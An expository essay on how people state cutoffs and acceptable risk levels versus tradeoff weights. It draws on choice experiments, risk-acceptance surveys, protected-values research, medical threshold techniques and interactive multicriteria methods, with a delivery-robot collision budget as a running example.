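Colombo, Glenk and Rocamora-Montiel (2016), in *Analysis of choice inconsistencies in on-line choice experiments*, let people decide whether their own choices were mistakes. They surveyed 201 people in Andalusia about organic farming in mountain olive groves. Each person made six choices among the current situation and two policies that would improve the environment or rural employment at a cost in taxes. Those who had chosen a policy at least once then stated the most they would pay for the best possible policy, which was better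 than any they had been offered. They were told to name an amount above which they would not pay even a cent more.

Even so, 112 people had at least once agreed to pay more than their stated maximum for a worse policy. This happened in 263 choices, or 24% of the total. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency and invited them to confirm or change each of these choices, they changed 108 and kept 155. In about a third of the choices they kept, the cost exceeded the stated maximum by more than 130%, which for a maximum of €10 means paying more than €23.

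### A wrong number, a strong preference or a change of mind

A person may break a stated cutoff for at least three reasons. They may have a real limit but have stated it in the wrong place, in which case an analyst can still use a hard threshold but needs a better number. They may have no limit, only a strong preference that they expressed as a limit because they were asked for one, and a penalty then describes the preference better. Or they may have learned something from the options and changed their mind, so the analyst should ask again after they have seen what is available.

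There is little evidence in the surveys that people broke their cutoffs because they were still learning their limits. If the tourists had discovered their limits by comparing treks, those who stated cutoffs afterwards should have broken fewer of them. The table's columns add up to 313 violations for cutoffs stated before the choices and 308 for cutoffs stated after. Bush and colleagues report no significant difference, although they tested the mix of broken cutoffs, not how often people broke them. Price cutoffs were broken somewhat more often when stated afterwards. In Spain, people stated their maximum after all six choices, so it should already have reflected anything they had learned. The rate of violations also stayed between 19% and 25% from the first choice to the last, with no significant trend, even though people quickly learned to answer faster.

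But researchers combine the features on choice cards to suit the statistical analysis, so the cards are a poor guide to which combinations exist, and people may have learned little from them in these surveys. Outside surveys, people do seem to respond to such information. Huber and Klein (1991), in *Adapting Cutoffs to the Choice Environment*, found that people adapt their cutoffs to the correlation between attributes and to the reliability of information, setting stricter cutoffs when the information is more reliable. The surveys don't show how often people break a cutoff because they have learned more about what is available.

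There is better evidence that people misstate their limits. Somebody who would pay €24 for a modest policy should be willing to pay at least €24 for the best one, so the €10 they stated for the best policy can't have been their maximum. Colombo and colleagues suggest that some people deliberately broke a soft cutoff because they disliked the alternatives more, or that people have only a vague idea of their maximum. The second explanation fits these answers better, because the stated maximum was for the best policy and should already have included everything that could justify a higher price.

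The choices could also be wrong. Nobody had to pay the tax, so a person who wanted to support the environment could easily choose an expensive policy in the survey. The 108 changed choices suggest that this happened often, although some people may have changed an answer just because a researcher called it inconsistent. The survey didn't invite people to correct their stated maximum, so someone who now thought it was too low could only keep the choice. The split between changed and kept choices is therefore a rough guide to how many choices were mistakes.

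Misstated limits would also explain why people seem to use cutoffs when they choose, but describe them badly. In *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules*, Ding, Hauser and colleagues (2010) review studies that infer people's rules from their choices. For roughly half to two thirds of people, rules that exclude options fit better than rules that add up advantages and disadvantages, and most of these excluding rules are combinations of cutoffs. In *Modeling non-compensatory preferences in environmental valuation*, Truong, Adamowicz and Boxall (2015) estimate the cutoffs themselves from choices. They worry that the cutoffs people state may be inaccurate, and that asking for them may influence later choices.

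It is harder to tell whether someone has a limit or just a strong preference. Ding, Veeman and Adamowicz (2010), in *The Influence Of Attribute Cutoffs On Consumers’ Choices Of A Functional Food*, surveyed Canadian households about canola oils that differed in price, country of origin, omega-3 content and whether they came from genetically modified plants. Respondents valued an oil less if it broke a cutoff they had stated, as Swait's model predicts. But someone who dislikes genetic modification is likely both to rule it out when asked for cutoffs and to avoid it when choosing. Swait's model may then attribute the avoidance to a limit when ordinary dislike explains both answers. Economists call a cutoff endogenous if it depends on the same unmeasured tastes as the choices.

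To check for this, the researchers predicted each person's cutoffs from demographic characteristics and used those predictions in place of the stated ones. They found some evidence that the stated cutoffs were endogenous. The method works only if those characteristics affect choices solely through the cutoffs. This is a strong assumption, because age or income could easily affect how much someone cares about price or genetic modification even if they have no cutoff.

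People's words sometimes show the difference between a limit and a preference. Ding, Hauser and colleagues had 143 students in Hong Kong write an e-mail telling a friend which mobile phone to buy for them. The students had a reason to be accurate because they could win a prize that depended on their instructions. One asked for a camera "better with 3.0mp, but at least 2.0", which gives an aspiration level of 3.0 and a cutoff of 2.0. Another had a budget of "about \$2000" (in Hong Kong dollars) and wrote that the price should not exceed it. The people who coded the e-mails found this too ambiguous to count as a rule. If a form had asked this student for a maximum price, the student would probably have answered 2,000, and an analyst might have excluded every phone above it.

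The e-mails were better than a form that asked for separate rules at predicting which phones the students would consider. In a second experiment, people had a chance to win a car worth up to \$40,000, and free-form instructions predicted better than CASEMAP did. These results suggest that some information is lost when a form turns everything into a rule, though they don't measure how often people break their cutoffs.

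Ignoring stated cutoffs is still risky. In the Spanish study, enforcing every stated maximum would have meant overruling 155 choices that people confirmed when given the chance to change them, but ignoring the maximums would have meant accepting 108 choices that people took back.

An analyst working with one person can do better by testing the cutoff with a tempting example. The manager says she will accept no more than 4 collisions, and the best robot within that limit earns 80 points. The analyst can ask whether she would accept a robot with 4.2 collisions that earns 100, then vary the reward. If she refuses however high the reward, a hard threshold describes her well. If she starts to accept at 90 points, she is treating the extra 0.2 collisions as a loss of 10 points, or 50 points per collision. She values avoiding a collision at 10 points within her limit, so the penalty for exceeding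 it is an additional 40 points per collision.

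## How do people judge an acceptable level of danger?

The cutoffs in those surveys mostly concerned prices, taxes and product features, but collisions can injure people, including pedestrians who gain nothing from the delivery. The level of harm that people call acceptable still shifts with the benefits and alternatives they have in mind. A new difficulty is that many people refuse to trade safety for anything else, which leaves an analyst without a weight and tempted to set the threshold at zero.

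### Inferring a level or asking for one

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable levels of risk from accident statistics instead of asking people. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between benefits and risks by trial and error, and that the statistics would reflect it. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, summarises his two main conclusions. Acceptable risk grows roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, they also accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives.

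However, if people tolerate a danger because they can't avoid it or don't know about it, the statistics don't show what they find acceptable. The cube law also depends heavily on how the analyst handles the data.

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands directly what level of risk they found acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Some participants rated the risks of 30 activities and technologies, and others rated the benefits. They gave the lowest item 10 points and scored the rest in proportion. Everyone then judged whether each current risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it would have to change to be just acceptable.

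This was a threshold question, but the instructions defined an acceptable level as one where further safety would not be worth its cost. To answer properly, participants had to weigh safety against cost 30 times without cost figures. The researchers warned them that the task was "difficult, if not impossible".

In 1978, participants called the current risk too high in half of their judgments, which is hard to square with Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. They accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered beneficial, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups. In 2013, they called only a quarter of the risks too high and two thirds acceptable, and the link with benefits had disappeared. A few of the 2013 results show how odd the stated levels can be:

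| Activity | Judged risk | Judged benefit | Times safer it should be (people who had rated risks) | Times safer it should be (people who had rated benefits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 60 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Skiing | 29 | 21 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Smoking | 56 | 13 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Handguns | 77 | 26 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 51 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Participants considered smoking riskier and less beneficial than skiing, but about as voluntary. Yet on average they were content with the risk of smoking and wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer. Perhaps they thought making skiing safer would be cheap and that nobody could make smoking safe.

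A few extreme answers may also have driven these averages, which are geometric means that count "acceptable" as 1. The figure of 7.9 for motor vehicles comes from only 33 people. If half of them found the current risk acceptable, the other half must typically have wanted vehicles to be about 62 times safer, and there might be nobody who wanted them about eight times safer.

### People accept options, not risks

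Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that no single number can express a society's acceptable risk. They reasoned that deciding what to accept means choosing between alternatives, and that the choice depends on which alternatives, values and beliefs people consider.

Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, illustrates this with driving. People who drive somewhere accept a risk because they want to get there. They may accept more risk to pass a slow car, or reduce it by waiting to drive home until well after the bars have closed, if waiting is little trouble. They choose a course of action, and the risk comes with it. For the same reason, the robot manager needed a different collision budget in each district, even though her values stayed the same.

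Fischhoff thinks that fixed limits hide such choices. A regulator might cap the lifetime risk of death for someone living at a factory's boundary at one in a million. The same cap applies to a worker who moved there for cheap housing and a short commute and to a child whose parents couldn't afford to leave when the factory opened, regardless of what either of them gains from the factory.

He also recognises why people want fixed limits. Designers get a clear target, and regulators can settle the question of values once and then let technical staff check compliance mechanically. He proposes calling a technology acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every person it affects. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, allows large gains for some people to outweigh losses for others.

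A penalty of 10 points per collision is open to the same objection as cost-benefit analysis, because the company earns the points while pedestrians get hit. A budget of 4 collisions doesn't solve this, since they could all happen on the same street. Fischhoff's test would require that each pedestrian be better off with the robots around, which is much harder to measure. He accepts that nobody could interview everyone about every technology.

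People seem to want self-driving cars to be safer than the human drivers they would replace. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable, some for self-driving cars and others for human drivers. The researchers compared the levels that equal shares of each group accepted, and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than that of current traffic.

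Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some city, and self-driving cars would kill 50. Someone whose threshold is cars four times as safe as human drivers has to reject them, even though that leaves the city with 100 deaths a year instead of 50. The person may have a reason, such as a belief that much safer cars will arrive next year, but researchers won't learn it from a survey that covers only levels of risk.

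In three studies with 4,566 people, published in 2021, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan attributed the extreme demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's tendency to think they drive better than average. Someone who believes their own risk is a quarter of the average has good reason to want a car at least four times as safe as the average driver. If they are wrong about their driving, correcting the mistake should change their threshold. The demand for a hundredfold improvement may also partly reflect dissatisfaction with road deaths in general, since Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants wanted ordinary vehicles to be much safer too.

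### Refusing to put a price on safety

The people discussed so far answered the question. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca studied people who don't. They introduced the term "protected values" for values that people resist trading off against others, especially economic ones. In their theory, a protected value expresses an absolute rule about actions rather than a judgment of the consequences, so people who hold one should care less about amounts. For example, someone who thinks that cutting down old forest is simply wrong may consider it just as wrong to cut down a small forest as a large one.

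In an additive model, such a person needs an infinite weight. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is coherent, and it causes practical problems even if it is. If an analyst averages people's weights and one of them is infinite, the average is infinite. If two people hold conflicting absolute values, no option can satisfy both. An infinite penalty per collision would keep the delivery robot parked, as a budget of zero did.

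In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react when someone else makes the tradeoff. A taboo tradeoff sets a sacred value, such as a life, against money, while a tragic tradeoff sets two sacred values against each other. In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could save a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant. The alternative was to save the hospital money in the taboo version and to save another child in the tragic version.

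Participants condemned the director for choosing the money. They also thought less of a director who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who did so at once. In the tragic version, long deliberation improved their opinion of him. People therefore have a reason to avoid questions about weights, apart from the difficulty of answering them. A manager who spends an hour working out what a collision is worth may look worse to her colleagues than one who immediately answers that no collision is acceptable.

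Some people refuse to state a tradeoff for reasons other than a protected value. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, describes people who feel that they lack the information to answer responsibly, or that elected officials should decide. An analyst can help the first group by giving them better information, and perhaps the second by explaining how officials will use the answers. Other people give the same number whatever the amount of harm, so the analyst learns little about what they value.

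People may find it easy to refuse a trade they consider repugnant, as the title of *What's bad is easy*, a paper on taboo values, suggests. Their refusals can also be consistent. In *Protected Values* (2004), Tanner and Medin gave people environmental dilemmas and described the same outcomes either positively or negatively. The wording strongly affected the choices of people with few protected values but had no effect on people with strong ones.

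An absolute rule, then, does very well on consistency, but it is less clear that people would endorse it on reflection. A person can state such a rule as a threshold of zero, without mentioning money, but setting any higher threshold means accepting some harm. Someone who won't put a price on an injury may therefore find "no more than 4 collisions" almost as objectionable as "10 points per collision".

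### Do the refusals survive questioning?

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firmly people hold these rules. They first interviewed 50 students about 13 situations, asking whether each was "never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits" or "acceptable if the benefits are great enough". The students answered "never acceptable" 57% of the time. Eighty per cent gave that answer for exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals, and 88% for building a water system with pipes found to contain lead.

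The interviewer then asked the students to think of a benefit that would justify each action they had ruled out. Those who had ruled out exposing the steelworkers could think of one in 46% of cases, and those who had ruled out the lead pipes could in 39%. But the students withdrew only about 10% of all their absolute answers, so many apparently kept the rule after finding an exception to it.

In a later experiment with a control condition, 63 people answered questions about eight issues, including deaths from vaccination, child labour and the extinction of species. Some then tried to think of counterexamples for all eight issues, some for four and some for none. Among those who did so for four, absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those issues but stayed almost the same on the other four (46% before, 47% after).

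The same experiment included threshold questions. In one, a vaccination programme would save 1,000 children from an epidemic, but the vaccine would kill some children. Participants stated the largest number of vaccine deaths at which they would still start the programme. Someone who cared only about the total number of deaths would accept up to 999. Across all eight issues, people who looked for counterexamples to every rule accepted harm equal to an average of 46% of the harm prevented before the search and 51% after it. In the vaccine case, these averages would correspond to 460 and 510 deaths, so a death caused by the vaccine would count about as much as two deaths from the disease.

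People with more protected values stated lower thresholds, so their principles affected these thresholds as well as their willingness to trade. The rise from 46% to 51% is small, and Baron and Leshner found a change in thresholds in only some analyses. They have stronger evidence that absolute refusals weaken.

But people who soften a refusal haven't necessarily said how much of one thing they would trade for another. In 51 cases, participants had refused a trade and then looked for a counterexample. They found no acceptable trade in 18 cases. In 20, they would accept the harm to prevent more harm of the same kind, such as losing some lives to save others. Only nine counterexamples named a different kind of benefit, and the other four were unspecific. Someone who would sacrifice one life to save ten may still refuse to accept injuries in exchange for faster deliveries. The threshold questions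 were also about trading like for like, which may have led participants to think of counterexamples of that kind.

Analysts can also test an absolute rule by making the harm less likely. People who insist that no money is worth a life will still cross a street to collect \$1,000, although a car might kill them. Baron and Leshner found that people made fewer absolute refusals when the probability or amount of harm was small. A rule of "never" therefore often has an unstated threshold, which an analyst might find by raising the probability of harm until the person objects.

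Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo tradeoff once someone presents it as routine or tragic. A safety engineer could therefore describe a collision penalty as a way to divide a limited budget between preventing collisions and preventing other accidents. That description is legitimate if it is true. If the tradeoff is really between preventing collisions and making a profit, people's answers won't show how they weigh those two.

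### Telling small risks apart

People who will put a price on a risk may give little thought to its size. The usual way to value safety is to ask what people would pay for a small reduction in risk and scale up the answer. The Cato Institute's *Health and Safety* gives an example in which a million people would each pay \$6 to lower their risk of death by one in a million, or \$6 million in total to prevent one expected death. For a reduction ten times as large, they should be willing to pay about ten times as much. If they would still pay only \$6 each, the implied value of preventing a death falls to \$600,000.

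The amount of a good often has very little effect on how people value it. In a survey from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were \$80, \$78 and \$88. Baron (1997) explains in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that people often judge how important a kind of good is and ignore how much of it is on offer. They seem to do the same when they rate an attribute's importance without regard to its range.

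Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments testing several other explanations for this insensitivity, including that people treat the payment as a donation or get a warm glow from giving. The results generally contradicted these explanations and fitted the idea that the type of good overshadows the quantity. Baron and Greene suggest that methods from decision analysis could make people's answers more sensitive to quantity.

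People who state a threshold still need to understand the probabilities involved. Zeckhauser and Viscusi write in *Risk within Reason* (1990) that people struggle to distinguish a risk of one in 10 million from one in 100,000. In a country of 100 million people, the first means 10 deaths and the second 1,000. Someone who thinks of both as "almost never" could accept either as a limit. This confusion distorts the value people place on preventing a death when they state a weight, but it directly changes how many deaths the rule allows when they state a threshold.

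There is little direct evidence on how often people make this mistake when they set thresholds, but some earlier results are relevant. Liu and colleagues found that acceptance depended on the logarithm of the risk, so with each tenfold reduction, roughly the same additional share of people accepted it. Respondents did react to the size of the risk, but so gradually that it had to fall enormously before half of them accepted it.

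In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, people wanted only slightly larger reductions for activities they considered riskier. The correlations (0.19 and 0.25) were not statistically significant, whereas in 1978 they had been 0.66 and 0.75. By 2013, people found the current risks of both handguns and X-rays about right, although they rated handguns nearly four times as risky. They may have been approving of whatever level of risk they were used to. But the risks people continue to tolerate may be the ones that are expensive to reduce, in which case calling them acceptable makes sense.

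People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* measured preferences in two ways. People with protected values cared less about quantity than others did on one measure, as earlier research had found, but more on the other. Insensitivity to quantity may therefore be partly a product of the questions rather than a fixed feature of how people think about harm.

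### Raising the risk until a patient says no

Medical researchers can find a threshold without asking people to name one. In the threshold technique, a patient repeatedly chooses between two treatments while the researcher changes one feature of one treatment. *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies* (van Overbeeke, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of such a survey for people with haemophilia, a disorder that prevents blood from clotting normally. They choose between their usual infusions and a gene therapy that might make infusions unnecessary.

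In the first question, both treatments lead to six bleeds a year and the same quality of life. The gene therapy offers a 90% chance of stopping the infusions, but doctors have studied its side effects for a much shorter time. In the next question, the researchers raise the number of bleeds with gene therapy if the patient chose it, and lower the number if the patient chose the infusions. After up to three choices and a follow-up question, they know roughly how many bleeds would lead the patient to reject the gene therapy. For example, a patient might accept it with seven bleeds a year but reject it with nine.

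When the feature that varies is a risk, the switching point is called the maximum acceptable risk. Despite its name, it depends on everything else in the comparison, as van Overbeeke and colleagues make clear. If the gene therapy offered only a 75% chance of stopping the infusions, the same patient should tolerate fewer bleeds. *Appraising patient preference methods for decision-making in the medical product lifecycle* (Whichello, Levitan and colleagues, 2020) accordingly classes the technique as an indifference method, one that looks for the point where a person likes two options equally, so the threshold the researcher reports is the patient's answer to a tradeoff question.

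Converting that threshold to a weight takes one division. Marsh, Hawken and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-centered benefit-risk analysis of transcatheter aortic valve replacement*, used a similar series of choices with 219 patients who had a narrowed heart valve. Surgeons can replace the valve by opening the chest or, less invasively, by passing a new one through an artery. In the researchers' example, a patient would accept an extra 2 percentage points of mortality risk to have the less invasive procedure. Their model covers mortality risks from 0.5% to 5.3%, a range of 4.8 points. If the less invasive procedure has a weight of 1, the weight on mortality is

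$$w = \frac{\text{range of the risk}}{\text{largest acceptable increase}} = \frac{4.8}{2} = 2.4.$$

A patient who would accept only 1 extra point would have a weight of 4.8. A person who tolerates less risk for the same benefit puts a higher weight on safety.

Van Overbeeke and colleagues chose this technique because haemophilia is rare and they doubted they could recruit the 100 or more patients a discrete choice experiment would need. They rejected swing weighting because, when designing the survey, they judged its questions too demanding for patients to answer without an interviewer's help. That judgment was not based on a measurement of how difficult patients found each method. The technique's first question supplies a starting level, so anchoring could affect the answers, as it does in the tradeoff procedure.

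An analyst could question the robot manager in the same way. One robot earns 80 points and has 4 collisions per 1,000 deliveries. Another earns 110 points and starts with the same collision rate. The analyst raises the second robot's collisions until the manager likes both robots equally, which happens at 7. The manager therefore accepts 3 more collisions for 30 more points, or 10 points per collision. But if someone writes down only that "up to 7 collisions are acceptable", the company will accept a robot that earns 85 points and has 7 collisions. Compared with the first robot, that is 3 more collisions for 5 more points, a trade the manager would have refused.

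## Which works better when both have been tried?

The robot manager's "up to 7 collisions" and her 10 points per collision came from the same series of choices, so they describe the same preference. To find out which kind of statement works better, researchers need to have people solve the same problem both ways. A few have done so since the 1970s, and neither kind has clearly worked better. In the earliest of these experiments, people did at least as well by trial and error. In medical surveys, where both approaches give a figure in the same units, the averages often agree, but the figures for individuals often don't.

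### Rates, levels, or trial and error

Wallenius (1975), in *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization*, compared three ways of planning production, inventory and labour for a fictitious company. The participants were business students and managers from industry. One method, by Geoffrion, asks the person to state tradeoffs, while the STEP method, by Benayoun and colleagues, asks for levels. Both are interactive. The computer proposes a plan, the person reacts, and the computer uses the reaction to propose another. The third and simplest method was trial and error.

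For the delivery robot, Geoffrion's method might start with a robot that has 1 collision and earns 40 points. The manager says how many extra points would make up for one more collision. If she says 10, the computer looks for the best robot at that rate, which has 4 collisions and earns 80 points, and shows her several robots between the two. She picks her favourite, states her rate again from there, and continues until she no longer wants to move. She has to give a new rate in every round, though no single rate has to hold everywhere.

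The STEP method starts from the best value of every objective, here 160 points and no collisions. No robot can achieve both, so the computer proposes the one that comes closest. With the objectives scaled by their ranges, that robot earns 98.9 points and has 6.1 collisions. The manager then names an objective she is satisfied with and says how much of it she could give up. If she can give up 15 points, the computer sets a minimum of 83.9 points and finds the safest robot that reaches it, which has 4.4 collisions. She states a level rather than a tradeoff rate, but she has to decide how much reward to give up before she knows how many collisions that would prevent.

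Wallenius was disappointed to find that trial and error seemed to work at least as well as the two structured methods, as he and Zionts explain in a chapter of *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (Bell, Keeney and Raiffa, 1977). He judged the methods from the user's point of view, including how satisfied people were, so the experiment is mainly evidence about whether people endorse the outcome. Satisfaction at the end of a session is only a rough sign of endorsement, because people haven't yet had time to reconsider.

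The problem was also well defined and well structured, which may have favoured trial and error. Someone who can try many plans in an hour and see the consequences of each needs little help to find a good one. Trial and error would work less well if each trial took a week or could injure somebody.

Wallenius and Zionts responded by designing a method with simpler questions. The computer proposes a specific exchange, and the person answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain" without stating a number. Each yes or no rules out some sets of weights, and the computer finds the best plan for a set that fits all the answers so far.

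In their worked example, a person values three objectives with weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, which the computer isn't given. It starts with equal weights, which lead to a plan that scores 24, 66 and 66 on the three objectives. The person then considers whether to accept 2 more units of the first objective in return for 0.5 fewer of the second and 4.5 fewer of the third. After four questions of this kind, the computer arrives at a plan that scores 48, 60 and 12, which is the best one for this person. Its final weights are 0.594, 0.160 and 0.246. The last two should be equal, but the weights are close enough to select the right plan.

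Buchanan (1994) had 24 management students solve two very different problems in an experiment with three interactive methods. The students' preferences among the methods varied significantly. An experiment with 24 people can usually detect only large differences, so the choice of method probably mattered a good deal to the people using it. But a person can like a method because it is quick or pleasant and still reach a poor decision with it.

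In *Capturing decision maker preference*, Corner and Buchanan (1997) measured how well each technique captured people's preferences and which technique people preferred to use. A random sample of business undergraduates faced a decision with three criteria. The techniques were the simple multiattribute rating technique, in which people give points to attributes, the Zionts–Wallenius method, and a free search called NAIVE. The experiment comes close to directly comparing stating weights with searching for a good option, but its summary doesn't include a winner on either measure.

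One experiment does favour aspiration levels. In *A Comparison of Aspiration Level Interactive Method (AIM) and Conjoint Analysis*, Angur and Lotfi (1997) tested how well the two methods predicted people's preferences for a house and for an MBA programme. AIM is an aspiration-level program that Lotfi had developed with Stewart and Zionts. In the version of conjoint analysis they used, people judge complete options, such as a house described on every attribute, and the analyst works out the weights that best explain those judgments. Angur and Lotfi concluded that the preferences derived from aspiration levels may be more valid.

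The comparison tests whether people's answers fit their other preferences, which is a form of consistency. However, the aspiration-level program gives users feedback on their levels, which they can revise as they learn, while ordinary conjoint analysis gives them none. Conjoint analysis might have predicted just as well if people had been able to see which house their judgments implied and then correct those judgments.

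### Starting points and changes of mind

*The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (Buchanan and Corner, 1997) tested whether the starting point affects the solution people choose in a problem with three objectives. The starting point anchored people who used the Zionts–Wallenius method, even though consistent answers should lead that method to the same solution from any starting point. The effect was not significant in a free search, where people decide for themselves which solutions to look at.

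This fits the anchoring that Sun and colleagues found when people matched apartments, so it may reflect a weakness of tradeoff questions in particular. But the two methods also differ in who controls the search, and Buchanan and Corner suspect that a method's structure determines how strongly it anchors people. An effect may also exist even if it isn't statistically significant.

People may also stay near the starting point because they dislike losing what they already have. In the worked example above, the gain from the first proposed exchange is worth 1.16 to the person and the losses are worth 1.05, so the person should accept. If losses felt 11% worse than they should, the person would refuse. The person should refuse the other two opening proposals anyway, so the computer would receive three refusals and stop where it started, at 24, 66 and 66, without finding the better plan.

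Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, use the same idea to explain why people stop searching so early. Suppose one option scores 1 and 2 on two criteria, and another scores 2 and 1. Switching from either option to the other means losing a point on one criterion and gaining a point on the other. If the loss feels bigger than the gain, a person will keep whichever option they started with.

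The evidence comes from 72 management students who chose a washing machine and a home in Helsinki. The students typed in aspiration levels, the computer listed options in the direction of those levels, and the students picked the one they liked best. They could change their levels and repeat this as often as they liked, but on average they stopped after 1.9 rounds for the washing machines and 2.3 for the homes.

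Even in so few rounds, 32% of the students contradicted an earlier choice of washing machine, and 18% did so with homes. One student preferred a machine that cost \$473 and took 65 minutes to one that cost \$484 and took 56. The student switched to the faster machine in the next round and went back to the cheaper one two rounds after that. Two of the researchers suspected that such students hadn't taken the task seriously, but when they used the program themselves, they also contradicted their own choices.

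Few students went back and forth like this, though. In 21 of the 23 cases with washing machines, a student passed over a machine and later chose it from a list that included the one they had preferred before. The student may have found the two about equally good. Korhonen and colleagues also had no group that stated tradeoffs, so the experiment shows people can be inconsistent when they use levels, but not that they are more inconsistent than people who use weights.

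The program filled in the best value of every criterion as the starting level, and many students kept those values at first. The researchers couldn't tell whether this influenced the final choices. Every student also started from the same washing machine, so the experiment can't show whether a different starting point would have changed their choices.

It does reveal one advantage of levels. Of the 72 washing machines the students chose, 42 could never have come first in a weighted sum of price, washing time and electricity consumption, whatever the weights. No single machine beat any of these 42 on all three measures, but for each one, an average of several other machines did. An additive model with curved score functions could still have ranked them first. With the homes, the same was true of only 4 of 71 choices, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the options.

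### How hard is it to choose a level?

The most detailed data on effort come from *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties* (Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 164 economics and business students in Málaga looked for the best balance between social, economic and environmental goals. The experiment compared three methods and shows how hard people find it to set levels compared with reacting to options. It can't show whether setting levels is easier than stating weights, because none of the methods requires people to state weights.

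In the reference point method, the students named a desired level for every goal, and the computer proposed several solutions. In NIMBUS, they started from an existing solution and chose, for each goal, whether to ask for any improvement, ask for improvement up to a certain level, keep the current value, let it fall to a limit, or let it change freely. In E-NAUTILUS, they started from a bad solution and repeatedly chose among several that were better on every goal.

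Each student used one method and then rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences were easy to provide (first round) | 5.52 | 5.25 | 5.13 |
| I had to work hard to find the final solution | 3.84 | 4.27 | 4.60 |
| I felt tired | 2.95 | 4.34 | 4.25 |
| I am satisfied with the solution I chose | 5.14 | 5.68 | 4.81 |
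| Average total time | 16.1 minutes | 14.1 minutes | 13.5 minutes |

Students found it about equally easy to provide preferences with each method. The small differences in the first row are not statistically significant, but those in the next three rows are. The students who set levels for every goal finished soonest on average, but they reported the most work and were the least satisfied. Afsar and colleagues conclude that a reference point is simple to state, but that the students struggled to decide which one would lead to a good solution. For example, someone can enter a limit of 4 collisions in a few seconds, but can take much longer to work out that 4 is the right number.

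Many of the students who set levels had also hoped for combinations that don't exist. Only 7 of 56 said the final solution resembled what they had imagined at the start, compared with 17 of 44 who used NIMBUS and 26 of 64 who used E-NAUTILUS. One explained, "Because my imagined situation is not real." When asked why they had stopped, 16 of the 56 gave reasons such as failing to reach a satisfactory compromise or being unable to make the program work, compared with 4 of the 44 NIMBUS users.

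E-NAUTILUS took the longest, but people found it the least tiring. Its developers call it free of tradeoffs because no objective ever gets worse. A robot manager using it might start with a robot that has 16 collisions and earns no points, then choose between one with 12 collisions and 30 points and one with 9 collisions and 20 points. If she takes the safer one, she gives up 10 points to avoid 3 collisions. She still makes a tradeoff, although it may feel easier because both options improve on the first robot.

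In an earlier and smaller trial by the same team, 16 students and researchers used both NIMBUS and the reference point method. Their ratings of the two methods did not differ significantly. When asked to compare them directly, nine found the reference point method easier to use, but 13 said they would rather use NIMBUS again and ten preferred its solution. The sample is small, so this is only a hint that the easier method may not be the one whose results people prefer.

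### Two routes to an acceptable risk

Medical researchers can compare answers from a choice experiment and the threshold technique in the same units, since both lead to a maximum acceptable risk. The comparison can show whether researchers get the same limit by searching for it directly as by calculating it from weights. It can't show what would happen if people set a limit without thinking about benefits, because both methods have patients weigh risks against benefits.

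In *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment*, Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues (2023) gave both a choice experiment and a threshold technique to 982 members of the British public. Participants imagined that they had a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years and could take a preventive treatment with side effects. In the choice experiment, they made 15 choices between two treatments and no treatment. In the threshold technique, the treatment always cut their chance of arthritis to 20%, and the researchers raised or lowered one risk at a time.

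In the choice data, lowering the chance of arthritis by one percentage point added about 0.05 units of value, and raising the chance of a serious infection by one point subtracted about 0.14. A 40-point reduction in the chance of arthritis therefore offsets an increase of about 14 points in the chance of a serious infection (40 × 0.05 / 0.14). The table gives the results for all three risks, in percentage points.

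| Risk | Acceptable increase, choice experiment | Acceptable increase, threshold technique | Highest level in the choice experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild side effects | 50.8 | 18.1 | 10 |
| Serious infection | 14.0 | 10.2 | 5 |
| Serious side effects | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

For the two serious risks, the confidence intervals overlapped, and Veldwijk and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods lead to similar conclusions. But the intervals for infection (10.9 to 17.1 and 8.9 to 11.6) barely overlap, and they stopped overlapping when the researchers analysed the choices with either of two simpler models.

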